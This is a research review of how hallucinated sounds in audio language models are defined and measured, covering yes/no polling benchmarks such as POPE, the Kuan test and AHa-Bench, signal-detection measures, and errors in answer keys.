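# Measuring hallucinated sounds and fabricated audio content in audio language models

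## What counts as a hallucinated sound, and the arithmetic of measuring it

An audio language model is a language model joined to an audio encoder so that it can answer text requests about a recording. A user supplies a clip and asks for a transcript, a description of the scene, or an answer to a question such as "Is a dog barking?" Older systems run a speech recogniser first and pass only the transcript to a language model. An audio language model takes in the sound directly, so it can also respond to tone of voice, the speaker's identity and background noise (Yang, Ho and Lee, 2025, *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models*).

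A hallucinated sound is a sound event, utterance or speaker that the model reports as present but the recording does not contain. A sound event is any nameable sound, such as a dog barking or a door closing. For example, a model might describe a short clip of ocean waves breaking on a beach as "Waves roll onto the shore while seagulls call overhead." If several careful listeners agree that there are no seagulls in the clip, the seagull calls are hallucinated.

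### From sound to text

*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides an audio language model into an acoustic encoder, an alignment projector and a language-model backbone. The encoder is a neural network that turns each short stretch of sound into a vector, a list of numbers that captures some of its characteristics. Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, both publicly downloadable, use encoders derived from OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, according to *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026). The projector, or connector, maps the vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The backbone then processes sound and text as one sequence.

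It writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Sun, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *From Attention to Semantics*, express each step as a conditional probability, which in words is

$$P(\text{next token} \mid \text{instructions},\ \text{audio},\ \text{request},\ \text{answer so far})$$

The instructions are the system's standing instructions, the audio is the sequence of vectors from the connector, and the request is what the user typed. Every input except the audio is text.

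Once the model has written "Waves roll onto the shore while", "seagulls" is a likely continuation from the text alone, because people who write about beaches often mention gulls. Researchers use the term "language prior" for what the model would answer from the wording of the request and its general knowledge, without the recording. If the recording has no gulls, the audio vectors should lower the probability of "seagulls", but nothing in the procedure guarantees that they lower it enough. Yang and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which models falsely detected sounds that were very common in their training data, and made this error more often when two sounds frequently occurred together in that data.

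The prior may not explain every case. Sun and colleagues give a real example in which Audio Flamingo 3 reported running water and people talking, then added "goat baas", even though a goat is not the most likely sound to accompany either.

### Mishearing, omission and wrong facts

A model that mistakes a cat's yowl for a baby's cry has also reported something false, but it misidentified a sound that was in the recording. Reporting "applause" in the ocean clip would probably be a mishearing too, since surf and clapping are both broad, hissing noises, but nothing in the clip resembles a gull.

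*Noise-Aware In-Context Learning for Hallucination Mitigation in ALLMs* (Huang, Zaman and Unoki, 2026) shows how much this distinction matters. Huang and colleagues had 13 models describe 1,000 clips and used a language model to compare each description with a reference that people had checked by ear. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, 18.19% of descriptions attributed a sound to the wrong source or material, while 10.25% included an event with no basis in the audio. Wrong sources were the most common of the four error types, or tied for most common, in every model. The paper counts all four types as hallucination, which gives Qwen2.5-Omni-7B an overall rate of 26.53%, whereas counting only invented sounds would give 10.25%.

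However, it is hard to tell mishearing from invention using only the model's output. A model that answers "a baby is crying" may have misheard the yowl or guessed from context, and its answer to a yes/no question about a baby is just as ambiguous. The difference matters more for fixing the model, because mishearing calls for a better encoder, while invention calls for a language model that relies less on its prior.

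Omission is the opposite error. A model that describes the ocean clip as "wind blowing" and never mentions the waves has left out a sound, whatever else it got wrong. Huang and colleagues object that yes/no tests tend to mix omissions with hallucinations. An accuracy score alone does mix them, because answering "no" to the waves counts as one error, just as answering "yes" to the gulls does. *AHA* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) deliberately lists event omission as a kind of hallucination, along with false event identity and two kinds of error about time. Under the definition used here, an omission is a failure to report a sound, so it cannot be a hallucinated sound.

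Wrong world knowledge is a separate kind of error. For example, a model might correctly report waves but invent the detail that someone recorded them at Brighton in 2009. Listening to the recording can't settle whether that detail is true.

### Two published definitions

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HalluAudio*, a benchmark of 5,720 questions about speech, environmental sound and music, define a hallucination as a claim by the model that the acoustic evidence does not support. They give three cases:

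- Fabrication: the model asserts an event that did not occur, such as gulls over the waves.
- Evidence contradiction: the answer conflicts with a definite property of the signal, as when the model calls the first wave louder and the second one was.
- Unjustified affirmative bias: the model answers yes on insufficient evidence, or none.

The first and last of these overlap, because a single "yes" to "Does this recording contain a seagull sound?" could be either. Only a pattern over many questions can reveal a bias. Zhao and colleagues also exclude "general capability errors", such as failures from complex reasoning or an ambiguous clip, but this exclusion can be hard to apply. Some of their questions ask how many times a speaker uses a word, and a model loses the mark for a wrong count whether it invented an occurrence or just counted badly.

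Soi and colleagues instead define hallucination by groundedness. A model hallucinates when it presents information as fact without support from the relevant evidence. The evidence for a "context" claim, which is about what is in the clip, is the audio. A "knowledge" claim, which is about a related topic, must be verifiable from outside sources. The Brighton recording date would be a knowledge hallucination. When judging knowledge questions, they don't count mishearing as hallucination because it is "a perception error, not invention".

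The two definitions differ most clearly in how they treat admitted uncertainty. When a model is asked which violin technique the player uses in a solo piano clip, Soi and colleagues accept "I cannot identify a violin technique from this clip" as grounded, even though it doesn't explicitly say that there is no violin. Zhao and colleagues treat a refusal to answer a valid question as an error, calling it "over-conservative hallucination behavior". This fits poorly with their own definition, since a refusal makes no claim. The choice affects scores. When people re-judged 1,000 HalluAudio responses for Soi and colleagues, they found substantially less hallucination than the benchmark's own scoring had.

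For hallucinated sounds in particular, groundedness seems the better fit, because a model that admits doubt has not reported a sound. It comes at a price. The usual summary is the hallucination rate,

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{responses judged to contain an unsupported claim}}{\text{all responses}}$$

and a model that answers "I cannot tell" to everything scores a perfect zero. Soi and colleagues concede that abstention can leave answerable questions unanswered. The rate also depends heavily on the questions. The 36.5% that they report for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash comes from questions written to induce hallucination, half of them about world knowledge, so it does not mean that the model invents sounds in a third of ordinary recordings.

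### Rates for yes/no answers

A measure of invention therefore needs a measure of hearing beside it, and yes/no questions provide both. Ask of the ocean clip whether it contains waves, and "yes" is a hit while "no" is a miss. Then ask about seagulls. This is an absent-sound question, a yes/no question about a sound that is not in the recording, so "yes" is a false alarm and "no" a correct rejection. Counting the outcomes over many questions gives three proportions:

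$$\text{true-positive rate} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{false alarms} + \text{correct rejections}}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{false alarms}}$$

The true-positive rate, also called recall or the hit rate, is the share of questions about present sounds that the model answers with yes. The false-positive rate is the share of questions about absent sounds that it answers with yes. Precision is the share of its yes answers that are correct.

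On a balanced test with 50 present and 50 absent sounds, a model that always says yes gets every present sound right and every absent one wrong, so its accuracy is 50%. Its true-positive and false-positive rates are both 100%, so its answers carry no information about the recording. A model that always says no also has an accuracy of 50%, but it never hallucinates. Some benchmarks report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is worse than accuracy here because the model that always says yes scores 67% and the one that always says no scores 0%.

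Balanced tests can mislead in another way, because most nameable sounds are absent from any given clip. Take a model with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. On a balanced test its precision is 90%. Suppose instead that only 5% of the sounds asked about are present, as when someone checks a clip with one sound in it against a list of twenty. In 1,000 such questions, 50 concern a present sound and 950 an absent one. The model says yes correctly 45 times and falsely 95 times, so its precision is

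$$\frac{45}{45 + 95} \approx 32\%$$

About two in three of the sounds the model reports are now hallucinated, although its true-positive and false-positive rates have not changed. Accuracy also stays at 90%, which is lower than the 95% a model would score by always answering no. Restoring precision to 90% at the same true-positive rate would require a false-positive rate of about 0.5%. A precision figure therefore means little unless we also know what share of the tested sounds were present.

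### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates an observer's ability to detect a sound from their readiness to report one. Psychologists have long applied it to people who hallucinate. *Hallucinations and auditory-verbal signal detection studies* (Medcalf-Bell, Moseley and Barkus, 2026) pooled 15 studies in which 1,391 people judged whether noise contained a faint voice. Hallucination was associated with a greater readiness to report a voice, with a moderate-to-large effect. Its association with the ability to detect a voice was weaker and inconsistent between patients and non-patients. A model's false reports may not have the same cause as a person's, but either poor detection or a greater readiness to report could produce them too. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) makes a similar argument about language models in general, which may hallucinate because they lack the knowledge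 or because their threshold for answering is too low.

The theory supposes that each question produces some amount of internal evidence, and that the observer says yes when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the average evidence for present and for absent sounds, in units of their spread. The criterion $c$ is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard estimates, which assume that the two spreads are equal:

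$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

Here $H$ is the true-positive rate, $F$ the false-positive rate, and $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. The model with rates of 90% and 10% has a $d'$ of 2.56 and a $c$ of 0. A negative $c$ means a readiness to say yes. Moving only the threshold, with $d'$ fixed, gives the following:

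| Criterion | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy, balanced test | Precision, 5% present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c = -1$ | 98.9% | 38.9% | 80% | 12% |
| $c = 0$ | 90% | 10% | 90% | 32% |
| $c = +1$ | 61.1% | 1.1% | 80% | 74% |

The top and bottom rows have the same sensitivity and accuracy, but one model often invents sounds and the other misses many. Dong and colleagues found a real pair like this among text models deciding whether to use a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini reached balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but the first rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the second used it on most examples.

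A negative criterion is one sign of yes-bias, a tendency to answer yes whatever the recording contains. Experiments on text models suggest that the criterion depends on the prompt as well as the model. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that when models judging whether a text was AI-written were told that 80% of the texts were, instead of 20%, the criterion shifted by 1.19 on average and sensitivity by only 0.14. The criterion can also reflect a preference for a particular word. Dong and colleagues reversed their questions so that "no" meant "act", and traced four models' apparent reluctance to act largely to a preference for answering "no". The equivalent check for the ocean clip would be to ask whether the recording is free of seagulls.

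Both $d'$ and $c$ need a hit rate that can vary. For the model that always says yes, $z(100\%)$ is infinite, so researchers usually add half a "yes" to each count and one question to each total. With 50 questions of each kind, this gives a $d'$ of 0 and a $c$ of about −2.3, as it should. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this kind of correction but describes a problem that the correction cannot fix. When the hit rate is stuck near its ceiling, $d'$ and $c$ both follow the false alarms and no longer separate ability from bias. A test made up only of absent-sound questions yields no hit rate, so neither number can be calculated.

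### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have approached hallucinated sounds in seven main ways, and each suits a different question.

- Yes/no questions show how often a model affirms absent sounds, and whether it affirms present ones any more often. The choice of absent sound matters. *Audio Hallucination Attacks* (2026) uses plausible ones, such as a cow in an outdoor scene, to probe reliance on the language prior, and random ones, such as beeping in a nature recording, to probe a more basic failure to use the audio.
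- Claim-by-claim checks of free answers show how much of what a model volunteers has support in the recording.
- Presupposing questions, which take an absent sound for granted ("How loud are the seagulls?"), test whether a model challenges a false assumption or builds on it.
- Silent and noise-only inputs reveal what a model writes when the correct transcript is empty.
- Signal replacement, which swaps the recording for silence, noise or another clip and leaves the question unchanged, shows whether the answer depended on the recording.
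- Misleading pictures test whether a model with vision reports a sound because it can see something that usually makes one.
- Studies of a model's internals look for the point at which a false report arises, and for changes that remove it without removing real sounds.

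## Yes/no questions about sounds that are not there

Researchers asked models about absent objects in images before they asked about absent sounds. An earlier measure, CHAIR, has a model caption an image and counts the objects in the caption that the image does not contain. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found it unstable. When they changed the prompt from "Generate a short caption of the image" to "Provide a brief description of the given image", the share of hallucinated objects in captions by LLaVA, an early vision-language model, rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. Some models also changed rank. CHAIR also needed elaborate hand-written rules to match the words of a caption to a list of objects, and those rules produced errors.

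### POPE

Li and colleagues replaced the caption with a poll. Their test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" and reads off the yes or no. It uses 500 photographs, each with more than three annotated objects, and six questions per photograph: three about objects that are there and three about objects that are not. The absent objects come from one of three sampling methods:

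- Random sampling draws any objects that the image lacks.
- Popular sampling takes the objects that are most common in the whole dataset and missing from this image.
- Adversarial sampling takes the objects that most often appear alongside the ones in the image, but are missing from it.

The second and third methods came from patterns in the models' captions. About half of the objects that models hallucinated in captions were among the ten most common in the dataset. In images with a dining table, close to 60% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables.

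Three of the five models that Li and colleagues tested answered yes to at least 95% of the questions, even when the absent objects were chosen at random. The best model, InstructBLIP, had a true-positive rate of about 94% under all three sampling methods. Its false-positive rate, calculated from its share of yes answers, was 16% for random objects, 31% for popular ones and 45% for adversarial ones, which are absent but plausible.

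A model's yes or no answers in such a poll might have little to do with what it would say unprompted, so Li and colleagues compared the answers with captions from the two models that didn't answer yes almost every time. InstructBLIP answered no for 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions, while MiniGPT-4 answered no for 1,445 and mentioned five. InstructBLIP also answered yes for all 664 objects it had mentioned, and MiniGPT-4 did so for 961 of 1,034. This is good evidence that when a model answers no for an object, it is unlikely to mention that object in a caption. It is weaker evidence about the yes answers that matter most here, which are those about absent objects that a model affirms when asked but would never have mentioned unprompted.

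The evidence that POPE is robust to wording is weaker. LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7% across four versions of the question, but LLaVA said yes to nearly everything, which keeps F1 near 67% on a balanced test whatever the wording. The audio version of the test was very sensitive to wording.

### The audio version

*Understanding Sounds, Missing the Questions* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, 2024) adapts POPE to recordings. Its clips come from AudioCaps, a dataset of clips with human-written captions, drawn from a larger collection called AudioSet. Each AudioSet clip has labels for the sound events in it. The test treats those labels as the truth, so every label on a clip counts as a present sound and every other label is a candidate absent sound.

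Suppose the ocean clip from the previous section has two labels, "waves" and "wind". Each label becomes a question about a sound that is present. Each sampling method also supplies two absent sounds, because the test uses as many absent sounds as the clip has labels. The invented picks below show how the methods differ.

| Method | Rule | Possible picks for the ocean clip |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two labels that the clip lacks | sewing machine, church bell |
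| Popular | The two most common labels in the dataset that the clip lacks | speech, vehicle |
| Adversarial | The two labels that most often occur with waves and wind, and that the clip lacks | seagull, rain |

Over the whole dataset, this gives 15,110 present-sound questions and another 15,110 absent-sound questions for each method. Kuan and colleagues used five wordings for the questions. They asked whether there is a sound of the object, whether the audio contains one, and whether the model has noticed the sound, can hear it or can detect it.

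Random sampling mostly picks rare sounds as the absent ones, because most labels in a long list are rare, while the sounds present in the recordings are mostly common. A model could ignore the recording, say yes to common sounds and no to rare ones, and still score above 50%. With popular sampling, the absent sounds are the most common ones, so the same strategy would fail and could even score below 50%. If a model's score falls from random to popular sampling, it may hallucinate common sounds in particular, or its score with random sampling may have come partly from the names alone.

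### What the 2024 run found

Kuan and colleagues ran the test on early open models, all of which newer ones have since replaced, so the results are history. To read them we need to convert the scores. The paper treats "no" as the positive class, which makes its recall $R$ the share of absent-sound questions that a model correctly answers with no. Since each set has equal numbers of present and absent sounds, the accuracy $A$ is the average of $R$ and the true-positive rate. In percentages,

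$$\text{false-positive rate} = 100 - R, \qquad \text{true-positive rate} = 2A - R$$

With random sampling, SALMONN-7B had a recall of 14.1% and an accuracy of 56.3%, so it answered yes for about 86% of absent sounds and about 98% of present ones. The table gives the converted false-positive rates for all the systems. The last two rows show a comparison system that passes captions from a specialised audio captioner to a text model.

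| System | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio-Chat | 67.2% | 79.2% | 83.4% |
| LTU-AS-7B | 53.5% | 59.5% | 55.8% |
| SALMONN-7B | 85.9% | 84.8% | 88.8% |
| SALMONN-13B | 71.4% | 68.3% | 78.7% |
| Captioner + LLaMA | 17.3% | 32.0% | 28.4% |
| Captioner + ChatGPT | 3.4% | 29.4% | 20.8% |

These figures come from runs in which the model sampled each word according to its probability. Kuan and colleagues also report runs in which it always chose the most likely word. In those runs, the popular and adversarial results for SALMONN-7B almost duplicate those for SALMONN-13B, although the two models differ widely on random sounds. That may be a copying error, so the sampled runs seem safer to use.

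Every system did worse on adversarial sounds than on random ones. Among the audio language models, Qwen-Audio-Chat's F1 dropped the most, from 46.1% to 26.8%. SALMONN-7B scored too low on random sounds to drop much further. Popular sounds were harder than random ones for four of the six systems, but slightly easier for both versions of SALMONN.

The F1 scores treat "no" as the positive class, so a model that always says yes gets 0%, and the scores are not comparable with those from POPE. LTU-AS-7B had the best F1 of the audio language models on random sounds, at 47.8%. Yet its accuracy was close to chance, at 50.1%, and it said yes to just over half of the sounds whether they were present or not. F1 still ranks it above models that could tell present from absent sounds to some degree but leaned heavily towards yes.

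In the chained system, the captioner describes the clip, Whisper transcribes any speech in it, and a text model answers the yes/no question from those two texts. With ChatGPT as the text model, the system reached an F1 of 80.7% and an accuracy of 77.1% on random sounds, against an accuracy of 65.3% for the best audio language model. However, its true-positive rate was only about 58%, presumably because the captions left out many sounds that were there and ChatGPT answered no when a sound wasn't mentioned.

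So the two kinds of system err in opposite directions, and F1 with "no" as the positive class favors errors toward "no". The sensitivity formula in the previous section gives a $d'$ of roughly 2.0 for the chained system on random sounds and 1.7 for SALMONN-13B, whose F1 was only 44.1%. The second estimate is unstable because SALMONN-13B's true-positive rate was almost 99% and the rates are averages over different wordings. Still, much of the F1 gap seems to come from how readily each system says "yes".

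The audio language models' scores depended heavily on how the question was worded. SALMONN-7B's F1 averaged 24.4% on random sounds, with a standard deviation of 29.5 points across the five wordings. "Have you noticed the sound of [object]?" gave notably high scores for all of these models. Scores for the chained system with ChatGPT varied by less than one point.

### Did the models misunderstand the question?

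Kuan and colleagues conclude from three results that the models recognise sounds well enough but struggle to understand yes/no questions. Most of the models described clips about as well as the specialised captioner, but the captioner chained to a text model did much better on the yes/no questions. Adding instructions before the question also improved the models' answers.

The first reason is weaker than it seems, because captioning a clip is easier than answering yes/no questions about it. A caption can mention only the loudest or clearest sound, while a yes/no question can ask about any sound. A model could correctly caption the ocean clip "waves crashing" without being able to tell whether there is a gull in the background. To show that a model could tell whether a sound was present and failed only at the question, Kuan and colleagues would have needed to compare its captions with its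 yes/no answers clip by clip, as Li and colleagues did for images. The argument also doesn't fit LTU-AS-7B, which wrote by far the worst captions.

The second reason is stronger. SALMONN and the captioner both build on Whisper, so a Whisper-based system can evidently extract enough from a clip to beat SALMONN's accuracy. But the chained system also has a different default, since it answers no about anything its caption omits. A fairer test would have passed each model's own caption to the text model.

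The third reason rests on eight prefix prompts, which Kuan and colleagues tried with randomly chosen absent sounds. These are the changes in F1, in percentage points, for the four most informative:

| Prefix prompt | Qwen-Audio-Chat | LTU-AS-7B | SALMONN-7B | SALMONN-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Listen closely to the audio before answering the following question." | +5.7 | −8.2 | +14.7 | +8.6 |
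| "Carefully consider the question before providing your answer." | +12.8 | −5.8 | +28.4 | +27.0 |
| "Focus on the given audio and answer the following question." | +12.1 | −12.3 | +32.0 | +17.4 |
| "Focus on the question and provide the answer." | 0.0 | −7.1 | +22.5 | +12.9 |

The first two rows favour their reading, because telling a model to consider the question helped more than telling it to listen. The last two rows count against it, because the three models that improved all gained more from being told to focus on the audio than from being told to focus on the question. Since the two pairs disagree, it's hard to believe that the models were responding to the meaning of the instruction.

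A simpler explanation is that the prefix prompts just make models say "no" more often. With "no" as the positive class, this raises F1 even if the models deny present sounds as often as absent ones. Kuan and colleagues report only F1 for these prompts, so their figures cannot rule this out.

A later study allows a better test. Hsu, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in Large Audio-Language Models via Audio-Aware Decoding*, reran the questions with and without the "Focus on the given audio" prompt, on both random and adversarial sounds, and reported accuracy as well as F1. On a balanced set the two together fix the recall. Writing all three as fractions, with "no" as the positive class,

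$$R = \frac{F_1\,(1 - A)}{1 - F_1}$$

and the true- and false-positive rates follow as before. As a check, the formula implies that Qwen2-Audio with the prompt said yes to 82.7% of the random set, and Hsu and colleagues report 82.6%. The rates without and with the prompt are:

| Model and absent sounds | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| SALMONN-7B, random | 98% → 98% | 87% → 60% |
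| SALMONN-7B, adversarial | 91% → 79% | 89% → 77% |
| SALMONN-13B, random | 99% → 99% | 76% → 63% |
| SALMONN-13B, adversarial | 89% → 88% | 82% → 84% |
| Qwen2-Audio, random | 95% → 92% | 81% → 73% |
| Qwen2-Audio, adversarial | 81% → 73% | 83% → 79% |

The prompt helped on random sounds, where SALMONN-7B falsely affirmed far fewer absent sounds and still said yes to those that were present. On adversarial sounds, it increased the model's denials of present and absent sounds by about the same amount, so F1 rose from 17.7% to 32.4% while accuracy only went from 50.9% to 51.1%. Qwen2-Audio lost more correct yes answers than false ones.

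These results fit better with a model that recognises the kind of scene than with one that detects the individual sounds but misunderstands the question. A model that recognises the scene can rule out a sound that doesn't belong there, such as a sewing machine, once something makes it less likely to answer yes. But it can't tell which of the sounds that do belong, such as seagulls, are actually in the clip. If the models had detected the sounds and only misunderstood the question, a prompt that corrected the misunderstanding should have helped with both kinds of sound.

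Hsu and colleagues found the same division with a stronger intervention. Their method runs the model twice, once with the clip and once with silence of the same length, and favours words that are more likely with the clip than with silence. At their recommended strength, Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on random sounds rose from 59.4% with the prompt alone to 76.2%, and its share of yes answers fell from 82.6% to 59.6%. So its output probabilities already contained useful information about random sounds, but a bias towards answering yes had hidden it. On adversarial sounds, its accuracy stayed at about 46%.

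The adversarial result is less secure for two reasons. First, Kuan and colleagues say the present sounds are the same for every sampling method, so a model's true-positive rate should hardly change between sets. It hardly changed in their own run, but in the rerun it is lower on the adversarial set for all three models, which suggests that the question sets were no longer quite the same. In the original run, SALMONN-7B answered yes for about 99% of present sounds and 89% of adversarial ones, which is poor but better than chance. Second, a sound that usually accompanies the labelled ones may be in the clip without a label, in which case "yes" is the right answer. Mislabelling can't fully explain the result, though, because the captioner with ChatGPT scored 70.4% on adversarial sounds.

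These results don't prove that the models understood the questions. In all five wordings, "yes" means that the sound is present, so the results don't show whether a model misread the question or just preferred the word "yes". On balance, the evidence supports a narrower claim than Kuan and colleagues make: the models had more information about implausible sounds than their answers revealed, and little or none about plausible ones.

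### AHa-Bench

The Kuan test asks only whether a sound is there. *AHa-Bench* (Cheng, Fu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) also uses mostly yes/no questions but covers many more kinds of error. It sorts hallucinations by source into three categories: semantic, acoustic, and "semantic-acoustic confusion". The version on Hugging Face has 906 entries, far fewer than the Kuan test. But people checked the AHa-Bench questions by hand, as Zhao and colleagues note in their comparison of benchmarks, whereas the Kuan test relies on existing labels.

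The AHa-Bench project page gives examples in English and Chinese, with answers from Qwen2-Audio, GLM-4-Voice and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They suggest what each category means in practice:

- Semantic questions are about the words. One asks whether a sentence mentions "peace" when the speaker said "piece". Another asks whether, according to the recording, Paris is in Italy. The speaker says that it is, so the correct answer is yes. Qwen2-Audio replied that Paris is the capital of France, which is what its language prior would suggest.
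- Acoustic questions are about the sound itself: whether it is present, how often it occurs, how long it lasts, whether a train is approaching, or whether a dog bark is really a person imitating one.
- Confusion questions set the words against the sound. A clip may contain barking but not the word "dog", or a speaker may talk about applause that nobody can hear. In one, a childlike voice claims to belong to a very old person, and the question asks about the voice.

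In the last category, speech in the recording can lead a model to a false yes, whereas in the Kuan test only the question or the other sounds in the clip can do so. When a speaker complained in Chinese that "our dog is barking again", Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that there was barking in the clip and cited the complaint as its reason. A sound can also lead a model to report a word that nobody spoke. Asked whether a clip of wind contained the word "wind", Qwen2-Audio said that it did and gave a time for it.

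Cheng and colleagues tested seven open models and report that all had difficulty, especially when they had to consider words and sounds together. The overall AHa-Bench score includes other errors, such as miscounting bell rings or misjudging how long a guitar plays, so it is not a rate of hallucinated sounds. The simple presence questions come closest to measuring that rate. The project page shows four of them, and Qwen2-Audio answered yes to all four, including when asked about a cat in a clip of a dog and rain in a clip of frogs. GLM-4-Voice got all four right. Four hand-picked questions can't establish a rate, but Qwen2-Audio's answers match the yes-bias that Hsu and colleagues measured in it.

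Scoring is difficult because models rarely answer with a single word. According to Soi and colleagues, AHa-Bench uses a language model to sort each reply into "Yes", "No" or "Unknown", then compares the result with the reference answer. They object that this kind of scoring can penalise models for admitting uncertainty and miss false details in a reply whose yes or no is correct.

Two examples on the project page support the first objection. In one clip, the speaker calls Earth a satellite of the Sun, and the reference answer to whether Earth is a planet according to the audio is no. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that the audio doesn't explicitly say, which is arguably the better answer, but a scorer would probably label it "Unknown". Another question asks whether a goat barks three times, with yes as the reference answer. Gemini got the count right but began its reply with "No", saying that goats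 don't bark and that this one bleats three times.

Qwen2-Audio has a different problem, which is that it often replies to the person in the recording instead of answering the question about them. On the "peace" question it offered the listener a piece of cake, and when asked to transcribe a request to name a favourite book, it suggested some novels. It clearly recognised the words. Of these examples, this is the closest to what Kuan and colleagues had in mind, a model that recognises what is in the recording but misses the question. But the resulting replies are neither yes nor no, so this problem can't explain why a model answers yes for most absent sounds.

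### Newer models

Allouche and Keshet (2026) reran the Kuan questions to test a new corrective method in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*. Without the method, Qwen2-Audio's accuracy was 56.2% on random sounds, 51.3% on popular ones and 50.1% on adversarial ones. SALMONN-7B scored 53.9%, 49.3% and 50.3%. Hsu and colleagues also found that these two models are close to chance on plausible absent sounds.

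In the same study, the vision model LLaVA-1.5 scores 76.0% on POPE's adversarial questions, while its predecessor LLaVA, which Li and colleagues tested, scored 50.8%. Later audio language models may well have improved in the same way. But even the 2026 study used audio models from 2024 and 2025, and researchers do not seem to have published results on either the Kuan test or AHa-Bench for models released in 2026. The more recent evidence comes from tests with a different design, such as *Audio Hallucination Attacks* and the open questions of Soi and colleagues. The 86% false-positive rate therefore describes SALMONN-7B in 2024 and is not an estimate for current systems.

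## What a yes/no score measures: yes-bias, crowded scenes and faulty negatives

When a model answers yes to a sound that the answer key lists as absent, the key may be wrong. *A Sensitivity Analysis of Multi-Event Audio Grounding in Audio LLMs* (Lee, Jung and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a key that lists "bird" as present and "animal" as absent. A model that answers yes to both is correct, but the test counts its second answer as a false alarm. The "animal" question is a faulty negative, meaning that it treats a sound in the recording as absent.

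### Errors in the answer key

The Kuan test seems to contain faulty negatives. In its file of popular questions on Hugging Face, *AudioHallucination AudioCaps Popular*, the question "Is there a sound of speech in the audio?" appears twice for the first clip, once with yes as the right answer and once with no. In the file of adversarial questions, *AudioHallucination AudioCaps Adversarial v2*, one clip is labelled as containing "explosion" but not "eruption", and another as containing "train" but not "vehicle".

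Both files also seem to have a worse fault. For the first three clips in each file, the sounds listed as present change with the wording of the question, when they should stay the same. One clip is labelled "explosion", "burst" and "pop" when the question begins "Is there a sound of", but "train", "speech", "child speech" and "kid speaking" under the other four wordings. Those last four labels match the next clip in the file, so the rows are probably misaligned.

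The original 2024 run probably did not have this problem. The captioner chained to ChatGPT scored almost the same under all five wordings, which is hard to explain if the questions in four of them were about another clip's sounds. The later reruns are more likely to have been affected. If they used files like these, many of the sounds labelled "present" were absent. That would explain why the models answered yes for fewer "present" sounds on the adversarial set and scored close to 50% there. This possibility also weakens the case that these models could barely judge whether plausible sounds were present.

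*RePOPE* (2025) estimated the size of the labelling problem for photographs by re-annotating all 500 images in POPE, the vision test that the Kuan test adapts. Among questions whose official answer was yes, 9.3% had the wrong label and another 13.8% had no clear answer. Among absent-object questions, label errors were least common in the random set, more common in the popular set and most common in the adversarial set. Some of the extra false alarms on plausible objects were therefore probably correct answers.

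### Choosing sounds that are really absent

Lee and colleagues built a much larger test and tried to avoid faulty negatives. They started with AudioCapsV2, a collection of about 90,000 clips with human-written captions. A language model extracted the sound events from each caption as pairs of a source and an action, such as (dog, barking), and skipped any described with "maybe". Human annotators then merged different names for the same thing, so that "kitten" became "cat" and "gunshot" became (gun, shooting). Dropping rare events left 71,174 clips and 578 event types.

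Merging names doesn't help when two different things sound alike, such as sizzling oil and splashing water, because a false yes could then be a mishearing. To keep such pairs out of the test, Lee and colleagues turned each event name into a vector and measured the similarity between vectors. For each sound $x$ in a clip, they removed the 30% of event types most similar to it, which is about 173 of the 578. If $D(x)$ is the set that remains, the candidates for a clip with $n$ sounds are the event types that survive every removal:

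$$\text{candidates} = D(x_1) \cap D(x_2) \cap \dots \cap D(x_n)$$

They drew five candidates at random for each clip, which gave about 356,000 absent-sound questions.

The filter works only if the vectors reflect how things sound. T5, an ordinary text encoder, ranks sizzling oil 230th in similarity to splashing water, so the filter would keep sizzling oil. Lee and colleagues instead used ReCLAP, an encoder trained to match descriptions to recordings. ReCLAP ranks sizzling oil 25th, so the filter removes it. The filter would probably also remove applause as an absent sound for a clip of ocean waves.

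This filter makes a false yes more likely to be a real error, but it also makes the test easier because it favours sounds that have little to do with the scene. Adversarial sampling instead selects absent sounds that would fit the scene. ReCLAP may also place seagulls close to waves, because the two often occur in the same recordings. The filter would then exclude the question about seagulls, which is the one most likely to reveal reliance on the language prior.

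The filter also cannot correct an incomplete caption. Captions usually mention the most noticeable sounds. If two people are talking quietly in the background of the ocean clip and the caption mentions only the waves, "person talking" counts as absent, and it is probably different enough from waves to pass the filter.

### Crowded scenes

Lee and colleagues tested Qwen3-Omni-30B, the 7B and 3B versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, and Audio Flamingo 3. All four got worse as the number of sounds in the caption increased. From clips with one event to clips with five, the true-positive rate fell by about 29 percentage points and the false-positive rate rose by about 8. Only 0.5% of the clips, roughly 350, have five events, so these figures are less certain than the size of the whole test suggests.

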